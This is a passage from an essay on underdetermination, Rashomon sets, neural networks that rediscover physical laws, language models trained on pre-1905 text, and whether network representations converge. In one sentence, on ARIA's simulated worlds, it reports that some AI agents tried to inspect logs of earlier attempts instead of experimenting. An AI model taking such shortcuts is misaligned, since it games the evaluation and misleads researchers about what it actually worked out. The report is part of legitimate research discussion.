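Laudan and Leplin added that theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support. The seminar notes *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020) outline their example, in which the theory of continental drift implies both that regions have changed climate and that the magnetic alignment of their rocks has changed. Magnetism preserved in old rocks supports the theory and so indirectly supports the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism. A true prediction may also provide no support. If someone claims that reading scripture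 causes puberty, a study of boys who read scripture and reach puberty is no evidence for the claim.

One reply is that there is reason to doubt a theory that always has some equally good rival, even if the rival keeps changing. But most philosophers want to see the rival before they give up a successful theory. The convincing examples come mainly from highly mathematical physics. One concerns the overall shape of the universe, which even an observer who lived forever might be unable to determine.

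Laudan and Leplin's argument applies only partly to machines. When two networks fit the same data equally well, researchers can often choose between them by testing them on new kinds of cases. Indirect support is harder to get, because it depends on stated connections between one theory and others, and a network trained only to forecast storms may have no such connections that anyone can read.

### Two theories or two versions of one

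Some apparently rival theories are the same theory in different notation. In the 1920s Werner Heisenberg described quantum mechanics with matrices and Erwin Schrödinger described it with waves. Each found the other's version repulsive, but in 1932 John von Neumann showed that the two are, in a sense, equivalent.

Classical mechanics is a harder case. The table gives three descriptions of a body of mass $m$ at position $q$ on a spring of stiffness $k$.

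| | Newton | Lagrange | Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the body | Position $q$, velocity $v$ | Position $q$, velocity $v$ | Position $q$, momentum $p$ |
| Central quantity | Force, $-kq$ | $L = \tfrac12 mv^2 - \tfrac12 kq^2$ | $H = \tfrac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 kq^2$ |
| Law of motion | $m\,\tfrac{dv}{dt} = -kq$ | $\tfrac{d}{dt}\tfrac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \tfrac{\partial L}{\partial q}$ | $\tfrac{dq}{dt} = \tfrac{\partial H}{\partial p},\ \ \tfrac{dp}{dt} = -\tfrac{\partial H}{\partial q}$ |

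In Lagrange's version, $\partial L/\partial v = mv$ and $\partial L/\partial q = -kq$, which gives Newton's law. Hamilton's equations give $dq/dt = p/m$ and $dp/dt = -kq$, so $p = mv$ and Newton's law follows again. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) includes the general theorem for any number of particles whose forces come from a potential energy.

Philosophers disagree about whether Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of classical mechanics are one theory. North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that they are not equivalent because they differ in the structure of their possible states. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, agrees that they differ and argues that Lagrange's version fits classical systems better.

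Barrett shows in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that whether the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics are equivalent depends on what one counts as part of each theory. For equivalence, he requires a translation that works in both directions, keeps the predicted motions, and preserves the relations among models within each theory. Such a translation exists when velocities and momenta correspond one to one and both versions keep positions separate from them. There is no such translation if one sets up the Hamiltonian version more generally, without that separation.

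The translation between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian models also fails for anyone who thinks only the motion matters. Doubling $L$ leaves the spring's motion unchanged, so by that standard $L$ and $2L$ are the same model. But the momentum $\partial L/\partial v$ also doubles, and Hamilton's equations become $dq/dt = p/2m$ and $dp/dt = -2kq$, so the translation produces two different Hamiltonian models. *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics* (Bradley 2025) extends the positive result to gauge theories, in which several descriptions can correspond to one physical state.

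For understanding a machine, this dispute matters less than the fact that a simple rule, $p = mv$, translates between the two forms. If a network trained on physics learned Hamilton's form rather than Lagrange's, people who knew either form could understand what it had learned.

*The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) discusses when apparent rivals may be treated as the same theory. For example, Maxwell's theory explained the current produced by a magnet and a conductor in relative motion differently depending on which of them moved. Einstein concluded that the two explanations described one situation, which required him to drop the idea of absolute motion. Frost-Arnold and Magnus think that, except in trivial cases such as a change of units, treating rivals as identical means dropping something that at least one of them appears to posit. They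 find no rule for when this is justified, because later scientists might detect what earlier ones dropped. Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, for instance, requires absolute velocity.

John Norton argued that if a short proof can show two theories to be observationally equivalent, the theories are probably versions of one theory, because such a proof must rely on some similarity in their structure. This reasoning doesn't extend to most pairs of neural networks. Researchers usually find that two networks are equally good by scoring them on the same test, and networks can get equal scores without being similar inside.

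### Counting the near-best models

In 2001, in the paper that Fazi later used, Breiman described cases where different models fit the same data equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman noted that two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that both models pass the standard tests, and reach different conclusions about how nature produced the data.

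Computer scientists have since turned this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, $\hat{L}(f)$ the average error of model $f$ on the data, and $\hat{f}$ the model in the class with the least error. For a small tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \epsilon\}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to this set.

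Researchers can now list the near-best models of simple kinds, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions about the input. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that regularly finds almost all the near-best small trees, using far less time and memory than a complete search. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that near-best models for the same data can differ substantially in structure, complexity, fairness and their predictions for individuals.

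Nobody can list every near-best neural network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) counts the near-best networks that particular training procedures reach, so the number it finds depends partly on those procedures. Counting each setting of the weights as a separate model can also exaggerate the variety. Ten units in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network computes the same function in every order if each unit keeps its connections. These orderings are versions of one model, much as a French text and its German translation can state the same theory.

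### How far equally good models can disagree

Suppose two classifiers each give the right answer in 90 per cent of 1,000 cases, so each makes 100 mistakes. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong. If they make the same mistakes on yes-or-no questions, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on different cases, they disagree on 200, or 20 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, the expected figure is

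$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%.$$

The upper limit shrinks as accuracy improves, to 2 per cent for two classifiers that are each 99 per cent accurate.

Marx and colleagues called such conflicts predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) and proposed two ways to measure them. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single near-best model disagrees with the best one. Ambiguity is the share on which at least one near-best model disagrees with the best one, and it can be much larger. If ten classifiers are each wrong about a different tenth of the cases, discrepancy is 20 per cent, whichever is taken as the best. Ambiguity is 100 per cent, because at least one of the others disagrees with it on every case.

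Models that give the same yes-or-no answers can also disagree about probabilities. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models classify every case the same way, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40.0 per cent.

Two models can make the same predictions on a dataset while relying on different inputs. If patients have a fast pulse exactly when they have a fever, one model can use temperature and another pulse with the same results. The models would disagree about a feverish patient who takes a drug that slows the pulse. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to this problem in practical systems. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The paper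 showed that such models can behave very differently on other kinds of data, even when their training runs differ only in their random starting points. Networks were much smaller in 2020 than they are now, so these results are better evidence that the problem occurs than of how common it is today.

### Whether the set includes a model in human terms

A large Rashomon set seems to favour incommensurability, because nothing in the data would steer a machine towards the model that people use. Rudin (2025) argues more optimistically in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if many different models predict well, some are probably simple enough for people to understand.

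Her argument treats models as points in a space where similar functions lie close together. A large enough Rashomon set may contain a ball of functions around some complicated curve. Smoother and simpler curves often lie near complicated ones, so the ball is likely to include a simpler curve. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this under certain assumptions, though the size of the set is often hard to compute.

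In an invented example, a clinic has 800 patients, 100 for each of the eight combinations of fever, cough and rash. A rule predicts "ill" or "well" for each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

| Patients | Ill, per 100 | Best rule | Fever rule | Cough rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough (200) | 90 | Ill | Ill | Ill |
| Fever only, with rash (100) | 52 | Ill | Ill | Well |
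| Fever only, no rash (100) | 48 | Well | Ill | Well |
| Cough only, with rash (100) | 48 | Well | Well | Ill |
| Cough only, no rash (100) | 52 | Ill | Well | Ill |
| Neither fever nor cough (200) | 10 | Well | Well | Well |
| Correct predictions | | 568 (71%) | 560 (70%) | 560 (70%) |

Changing the best rule's answer for one of the four middle groups reduces the number of correct predictions by only four. With a tolerance of one percentage point, or eight patients, a rule can differ from the best rule in up to two of these groups, so the Rashomon set has $1 + 4 + 6 = 11$ rules. It includes "ill if feverish" and "ill if coughing", which are much easier to understand than the best rule. But these two rules give different answers for half the patients. A doctor who uses fever has no reason to expect a machine to use it too, but loses little accuracy by keeping the concept.

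The example depends on noise, meaning that patients with the same symptoms have different outcomes. If illness followed the best rule exactly, changing any of its answers would misclassify 100 patients, so the set would contain only that rule. The fever rule would be right only 75 per cent of the time. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of the way people train models. As Rudin explains it, noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so analysts choose a simpler class, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

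Her experience with New York's power grid fits this account. She and her colleagues tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes from very noisy records, some dating back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. Engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped the team correct the data.

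Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker where the input determines the answer, as when a network decides whether a photograph shows a chair. She includes language in this group, though the description fits some language tasks better than others. Most texts could continue in several ways, so predicting the next word is noisy, yet large networks do it far better than small models. For simple models to match complicated ones, noise is therefore not enough, and the simple models must also be able to approximate the complicated ones, as Rudin's argument requires.

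A simple model may also use terms that don't correspond to human concepts. Rudin's examples use inputs that people have already named, such as a patient's age. A short rule about the brightness of six pixels would be simple, but nobody would recognise it as a concept. Her argument is therefore more convincing where people have already chosen useful variables than where a machine finds its own. Even when a simple substitute exists, it does not explain what the machine is doing.

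### Whether more data or more tasks would shrink the set

More data make it easier to detect that one model is slightly better than another. In the clinic, the best rule beats the fever rule by one percentage point. If researchers compared the two on 800 new patients, the typical chance error in the measured gap would be about 1.8 points. With 10,000 patients it would be 0.5 points, small enough to detect the difference. But *VAR* (2025) summarises theoretical work implying that any finite dataset will leave several good models that nobody can tell apart.

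The fever rule and the cough rule are equally accurate, so data from more patients would not separate them, but a new measurement might. If a blood test showed almost conclusively who was ill, good models would use it instead of either rule. For someone who thought of the illness in terms of fever, this would be a change of concept.

Adding a task can also help distinguish between models that fit the same data equally well. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a definition that requires models to perform similarly on every measure in a list. If the tolerances stay the same, adding measures to the list can only rule models out. Some researchers use similar reasoning to explain why networks converge, claiming that more tasks leave fewer solutions. However, this claim assumes that one set of internal categories has to serve all the tasks. A large network could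 learn and keep a separate rule for each task.

Reducing the number of solutions also doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones more human-like. If a second clinic treated many people with harmless coughs, a learner that needed one rule for both clinics would have to give up the cough rule. But if those people had harmless fevers instead, it would have to give up the rule that the doctor used.

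## Experiments in which neural networks learn physics from data

When many models fit the same data equally well, training produces one of them, which researchers can then examine. Physics suits these experiments because physicists already have variables to compare with the network's. In a typical experiment, researchers train a network on measurements of a system they understand, without giving it their variables, and then look for those variables inside it. What they find depends on how much freedom the network had and how thoroughly they search.

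### Mars and the sun

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues built a network called SciNet. One part compresses observations into a few numbers, called latent neurons, and another part makes predictions from those numbers alone. In the astronomy experiment, the input was the directions of Mars and the sun as seen from the earth. The researchers simulated 3,665 weekly observations, enough to cover Copernicus's lifetime, and assumed circular orbits. SciNet used two latent neurons to predict both directions in later weeks. Its errors were below 0.4 per cent, according to the review *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019).

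The latent neurons stored weighted sums of two other angles, the positions of the earth and Mars as seen from the sun. The researchers had never given the network the second of these. But they had allowed it to update each latent number from week to week only by adding a fixed amount. On circular orbits the earth's angle $\phi_E$ grows by 6.9 degrees a week and Mars's angle $\phi_M$ by 3.7, so any combination

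$$r = a\phi_E + b\phi_M + c$$

grows by the fixed amount $6.9a + 3.7b$. The direction of Mars in our sky breaks the rule, because Mars regularly seems to stop and move backwards. The rule therefore left few alternatives to the angles that SciNet found. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that what makes a representation good is a choice people make and not a property of the physical system. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) used the same set-up and obtained the same kind of combinations.

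The researchers describe SciNet's variables as heliocentric, but Ptolemy could have used them too. The sun's direction from the earth is $\phi_E$ plus half a turn, so the input already contained one of the two angles. To get from the earth to Mars, one can go from the earth to the sun and then from the sun to Mars. Ptolemy's model, in its simplest form, takes the same two steps in the opposite order. Mars moves on a small circle, where its angle matches the sun's direction, and the centre of that circle travels round the earth at the angle $\phi_M$. Both astronomies can use SciNet's variables, so the variables don't settle whether the earth or the sun stands still.

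The number of variables depended less on the researchers' choices. For a pendulum that gradually slows, SciNet had three latent neurons and used two, one for the frequency and one for the damping. In a quantum experiment, its errors dropped once it had two latent neurons for a single qubit (the simplest quantum system) and six for a pair. Physicists need the same numbers of quantities to describe these states. Iten and colleagues suggest that such a count could be informative even when nobody has a hypothesis about what the variables mean.

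### Counting variables in videos

In *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on videos of moving things, including a double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another. The network learned to predict the next frames while passing everything through a layer of 64 numbers. The researchers estimated how many independent quantities were varying in that layer, then trained another network to compress the 64 numbers to that many variables.

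For the double pendulum, the method estimated 4.7 variables, close to the four that physicists use, which are the angle and turning speed of each rod. Two of the network's four variables roughly matched the angles. The team tried to match the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations, but nothing fitted well. When they restarted the training, the network produced the same number of variables, but different ones. The method also gave about eight variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, systems for which physicists have no agreed short list.

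We should expect the variables to change. If an angle $\theta$ and a speed $\omega$ are enough to predict a pendulum's motion, so are $\theta + \omega$ and $\theta - \omega$ in suitable units, or any other smooth, reversible rearrangement of the two. SciNet's rule of steady change excluded most such rearrangements, and Chen and colleagues had no comparable rule. Their unfamiliar variables may therefore be rearrangements of the familiar ones. If so, they can be translated, although the translation may be too long to be useful, and someone who knew only the unfamiliar variables would have to rediscover the idea of speed.

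### Recovering gravity from planetary records

Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on thirty years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons. They built much of Newton's framework into the network. It assigned each body an adjustable number as its mass and calculated equal and opposite forces between each pair of bodies. It then divided the total force on each body by its mass to get its acceleration. Training had to find the masses and how the force varied.

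The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of numbers, to the forces the network had learned. It returned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The estimated masses were also close to the accepted values. The network learned the inverse-square law from data, but the researchers had supplied the concepts of force and mass.

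Newton's law does not fit real planets exactly. Over thirty years, Mercury's orbit turns about 13 arc-seconds more than Newton's theory predicts. Symbolic regression trades accuracy against length, so it ranks a short formula with a tiny error above a long one without the error. The method can therefore return an older theory from data that slightly contradict it. This is useful to a physicist who wants the main effect, but it biases the comparison towards familiar laws.

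### Predicting orbits without Newton's force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave a network much more freedom. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would appear next. The network had 109 million weights, and its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

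The researchers trained the network a little further on a related task and examined how it generalised. They did not search its internal numbers for force, because many patterns may be readable there that the network never uses. Physicists who understood the orbits as Newton did could work out the force on a planet from a few examples. The transformer received 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system and predicted the rest badly. The researchers also trained it further on 10,000 systems, then fitted formulas to its force predictions in five separate samples and obtained five unrelated laws. One made the force depend on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time, so the test could find the law when the right variables were available.

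They ran a similar test with the board game Othello, using a score for how often a network treats two move sequences alike when both lead to the same board. If $\phi(x)$ is the board after sequence $x$, and $m_D(x)$ is the network's answer after a little training on a dataset $D$, the score is

$$P\bigl(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr).$$

A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. Yet the trained models' top predictions were legal moves about 90 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. This grouping differs from a player's concept of a position, but anyone who knows the rules can understand it.

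The transformer had little need to learn about force to predict the orbit data. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved on an exact ellipse and Kepler's geometric rules were enough. Newton's theory does better than Kepler's where planets disturb each other, and it covers falling apples and tides too. The input was also coarse, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 steps of about 2.1 million kilometres. In a week the sun's pull draws the earth about 1.1 million kilometres away from a straight line, about half a step. Acceleration would have been hard to see in neighbouring weekly observations, but half of the sequences used six-month intervals, where it is obvious.

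*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigated why the force had failed to appear. Representations of force emerged when the network used continuous coordinates and had access to only the most recent positions. A network with a long record can fit an ellipse, but one with a short record has to work from the planet's present motion. Restricting the network to recent positions resembles Newton's assumption that the present state determines what happens next, so the researchers had again supplied part of the concept, though less of it than Lemos and colleagues did.

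Neither convergent realism nor incommensurability describes the original transformer well. It had not refined Newton's theory, and if it applied different rules to different samples, as Vafa and colleagues conclude, it also had no rival theory to translate.

### Requiring one theory for several systems

Requiring the same rules to cover many cases encourages a learner to form general concepts. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* Each of their networks learned a separate function for each physical system and combined that function's derivatives into an equation of motion shared by all the systems. Hamilton's and Lagrange's versions of mechanics both have this form. They trained many copies of the network from different random starting points and compared the resulting equations.

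On simple systems the networks tended towards Hamilton's theory, but they moved to Lagrange's as the researchers added more complicated systems. The copies came to agree more, though some still settled into separate groups, and the starting point strongly affected which terms survived. The networks probably switched because the momentum in Hamilton's equations stops being proportional to velocity in relativistic systems.

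This is some of the best evidence for convergence among these experiments, because adding data reduced the number of rival theories, as a realist expects. But the design of the networks allowed only theories built from the derivatives of a single function. Two networks that agreed on Lagrange's form therefore agreed within a family of theories that human physicists invented. The experiment cannot show whether networks without that restriction would have found a theory in that family.

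AI-Newton, which Fang, Jian and colleagues described in 2025, is a program that manipulates formulas, not a neural network. It received noisy measurements from 46 mechanics experiments with balls, springs and similar objects. It could define new quantities, look for laws connecting them and try to extend each law to further experiments. For instance, it could define a fixed property of a ball by how far the ball stretched a given spring when hung from it, much as a physicist measures weight. It arrived at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. The program wrote out its definitions, so researchers did not have to search for human concepts inside it. However, they had supplied the operations for building definitions, including rates of change, and had chosen experiments that Newton's mechanics explains.

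| Experiment | What the researchers fixed | What training or search determined | The human concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars and the sun | Two variables that change at a steady rate | Which variables | Angles found, with few alternatives allowed |
| Videos | Compression to as few variables as possible | How many variables, and which | Number found; only the angles roughly matched, after a search |
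| Planetary records | Forces between pairs of bodies, masses, laws of motion | Values of the masses and the formula for the force | Force and mass built in, inverse-square law found |
| Simulated orbits | Input as a sequence of positions | Everything the network used to predict them | Force not found, despite a test designed for it |
| Several systems, one equation | A function whose derivatives give the motion | The function and the equation | Lagrange's form found within a human family of theories |
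| AI-Newton | Objects, coordinates and rules for making definitions | The definitions and laws | Mass and energy found using supplied operations |

In *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025), Aguilar and Aguirre criticise this line of work for solving problems that people have already defined. A physicist who forms a new concept often changes the problem. Their alternative is a program that reconstructs Einstein's path to the relativity of time. It treats concepts as types, as a programming language distinguishes numbers from text, and applies rules such as swapping an assumption with a conclusion. They took these types and rules from Einstein's reasoning, so the program shows that his steps can be made explicit, but not that a machine would have taken them unprompted.

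### Language models that stop before the discovery

A language model trained on modern textbooks has already learned Einstein's conclusions. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling it to behave as though it lived earlier does not reliably remove later knowledge. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead turns landmark discoveries into puzzles with the technical terms removed, but a model trained on the solution may recognise the puzzle.

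Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similar assessment based on known scientific breakthroughs.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model's training is difficult. Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, a cutoff too late to test whether a model could discover relativity. Old books are reissued with new prefaces, and library catalogues sometimes give wrong dates. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that, despite a filter, Talkie had learned about the Second World War and the United Nations. Its developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers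 in a later stage of training, which may also have introduced modern ideas.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested for leaks of later text into the training data by measuring how surprising 2,344 events dated between 1700 and 2025 were to models. Surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff date, as it should. However, a model could do well on this test even if its training data included one misdated physics book.

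Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project of 2026 comes closest to Hassabis's experiment. Its models have 3.29 billion weights, and one of them, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens published before 1905. Hla trained another to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that it scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, that a later version surpassed it, and that its starting model was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model of that size was trained on some later data, and Hla built a stricter version without it.

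Even with perfectly clean text, this would test only part of a discovery. Hla chose the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay because physicists now know that these overturned the old theories, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many unexplained results were important. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because GPT-1905 was trained on only about 15 per cent as much text as Talkie. The failure could reflect its size, and a much more capable model might succeed.

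Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that language models could make a leap like Einstein's from Newton's theory of gravity to general relativity. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his argument. Networks learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and in Einstein's day Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce. The known exception was Mercury's orbit, and Zahavy expects that a machine would have explained it by proposing a hidden planet, as astronomers did. He thinks Einstein got further by imagining how it would feel to fall freely.

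But Einstein also had a problem that needed no new data. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity does not allow. A system that looked for contradictions between its theories would have had this one to work on. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such systems, which would adopt provisional axioms, derive consequences and revise the axioms when contradictions appear. The paper also cites Hla's attempt, and concludes that no AI has yet made a discovery by successfully using a new principle or inventing a mathematical framework.

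Another way to avoid leaks is to invent a world with unfamiliar laws. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, asked AI agents to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents tried to inspect logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. Researchers can prevent this, but they still have to write the rules, so they already have concepts that describe those rules.

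### Theories that machines may be unable to explain

Shalyt and colleagues also raise "a provocative possibility" that some AI discoveries may rely on new kinds of mathematics that the AI could not explain to people, though it might communicate them to other AI systems. Trying to understand such discoveries might then only slow progress. This would be the fourth outcome for a human concept, in which people cannot learn its replacement.

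Their evidence for this is indirect. Cooperating programs can drift from ordinary language into codes suited to their task, and researchers have trained language models to reason in internal numbers instead of words. In both cases the systems stopped using human language because training did not require it. People may still be able to learn such codes, just as they can learn a stenographer's shorthand.

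There is better evidence that machines will often supply no theory at all. Early discovery programs produced equations, while the most prominent recent systems, such as GraphCast for weather, predict accurately without stating any laws. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the change to incentives that reward accurate prediction. On this view, much of the opacity comes from what people have asked for. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that machines may go further and produce correct theories that rest on intermediate ideas no person chose or can follow. Scientists could then use the theories without knowing where they fail.

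Some subjects may also have no short theory. Shalyt and colleagues note that physics has benefited from separation of scales, which lets people describe a gas by its temperature and ignore the molecules. Where small and large effects cannot be separated, as in parts of chemistry and biology, an accurate but opaque predictor may be the best available. They think it is hard to tell such a case from an unfinished theory. A fire that takes 24 variables to describe could be either.

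They add that people might miss an important discovery if machines reasoned in terms people could not interpret. One remedy they suggest is to measure how far a machine compresses the data it predicts. This could show that a system had found some regularity before anyone knew what it was, although a compact code for many separate rules would also score well.

### From known answers to unknown physics

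Experiments with known answers can show that learners are able to arrive at human concepts they did not start with, and one clear case is enough to establish this. SciNet came to represent an angle that was not among its inputs, and AI-Newton rediscovered the conservation of energy. These experiments can also show what makes a concept appear, because researchers can change one condition at a time, as *From Kepler to Newton* did with the length of the record.

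These experiments are poor evidence about how often a more capable learner would keep human concepts. Researchers choose pendulums and planets because short human theories of them exist. They also choose restrictions, such as steady change or forces between pairs, that suit those theories. Iten and colleagues report that SciNet worked on every example they tried, so they did not leave out failures, but they still chose the examples. Simulated data also limit what a network can discover. A simulation that follows Newton's laws contains nothing that conflicts with them, so a network trained on it could find an equivalent version of Newton's mechanics but could never find relativity. Iten and colleagues hoped for new formulations of quantum mechanics that would likewise be equivalent to the existing theory.

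Researchers can also recognize a network's variables more easily when they know the answer. Iten and colleagues could plot SciNet's latent numbers against the angles of the Earth and Mars because they already had those angles. They concede that extracting insight from entirely new representations remains difficult. The difficulty arises even with a double pendulum. Chen and colleagues knew all four textbook variables but could not identify two of the variables their network found.

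In an unsolved field, people have to judge a theory without a known answer to check it against. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity by the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who worked on it extensively with the language model GPT-6 Astra. The theory covers space without matter. According to the report, Chandrasekaran claims that it gives finite answers where calculations normally give infinities, and it recovers the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the physicist Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt.

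Physicists would expect any theory of quantum gravity to recover Einstein's equations, whether a person or a machine proposed it. If they reject every machine theory that fails this test, this strategy, which Boyd described in human science, will also account for some of the agreement between machine theories and human physics.

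## Measurements of whether different networks represent things alike

The physics experiments compared a network's variables with ones that physicists already had. Researchers can also compare networks with each other, which requires no known answer. If networks with different designs and training data represent things alike, a convergent realist can attribute this to their learning about the same world, while a sceptic can attribute it to their learning from human data. Researchers first have to establish how much the networks agree, which they dispute.

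### One representation for pictures and words

In The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues expect networks' representations to converge further as the networks grow, learn from more data and are trained on more tasks. They call the shared model at the end of this convergence the platonic representation, after Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows that objects cast on a cave wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, so a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text should come to represent the same events as alike.

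Some of their evidence comes from other people's model-stitching experiments, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map and check whether the hybrid still works. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with networks trained on two different photo collections. The hybrids performed well, and the early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones.

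Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks represented images more similarly than the weaker ones did. They also gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why different networks' representations might converge. Every extra task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that does many tasks. Larger networks have more capacity, so if one representation is best, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones, which may end up with different, worse representations. Training also favours simple solutions, and they think it does so more strongly in larger networks, which would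 keep those networks from fitting the same data in different complicated ways.

Like the argument from more tasks, the arguments from capacity and simplicity rest on further assumptions. Greater capacity makes networks' representations more alike only if there is a single best representation. What counts as simple depends on the network's design, and the vision and language models in the main comparison are all transformers.

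Huh and colleagues also prove a convergence result for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. It measures the similarity of $a$ and $b$ by multiplying their two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up. At its best, this similarity equals, apart from a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

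where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. If smoke and fire each turn up in 1 per cent of moments, and both turn up in 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. Two such networks, one trained on each, then end up with the same similarities.

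Real pictures have many possible captions, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their result is also about frequencies in data. They allow that an "event" may be just a label for matching observations, in which case the proof implies nothing about what exists.

### Counting shared neighbours

Networks encode things with different numbers, so researchers compare which items each network places close together. For each item $i$ they find its $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and count the ones that appear in both sets. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share,

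$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

The table gives an invented example in which each network places five items along a line. It lists each item's two nearest neighbours, nearest first.

| Item | Place in A | Nearest in A | Place in B | Nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | Wolf, cat | 1 | Cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | Dog, cat | 4 | Dog, cat | 2 |
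| Cat | 3 | Wolf, dog | 0 | Dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 10 | Bus, cat | 10 | Bus, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | 12 | Car, cat | 9 | Car, wolf | 1 |

With $k = 2$ the networks share 8 neighbours out of 10 and score 0.8. With $k = 1$ only the wolf, the car and the bus have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the score is 0.6. Both networks separate animals from vehicles, but one places the dog closer to the wolf and the other places it closer to the cat.

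Unrelated networks would also share some neighbours by chance. Each network picks $k$ of the other $n-1$ items, so a neighbour in A has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being a neighbour in B too. In the example, the chance level is 0.5 for $k = 2$ and 0.25 for $k = 1$, so the score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks.

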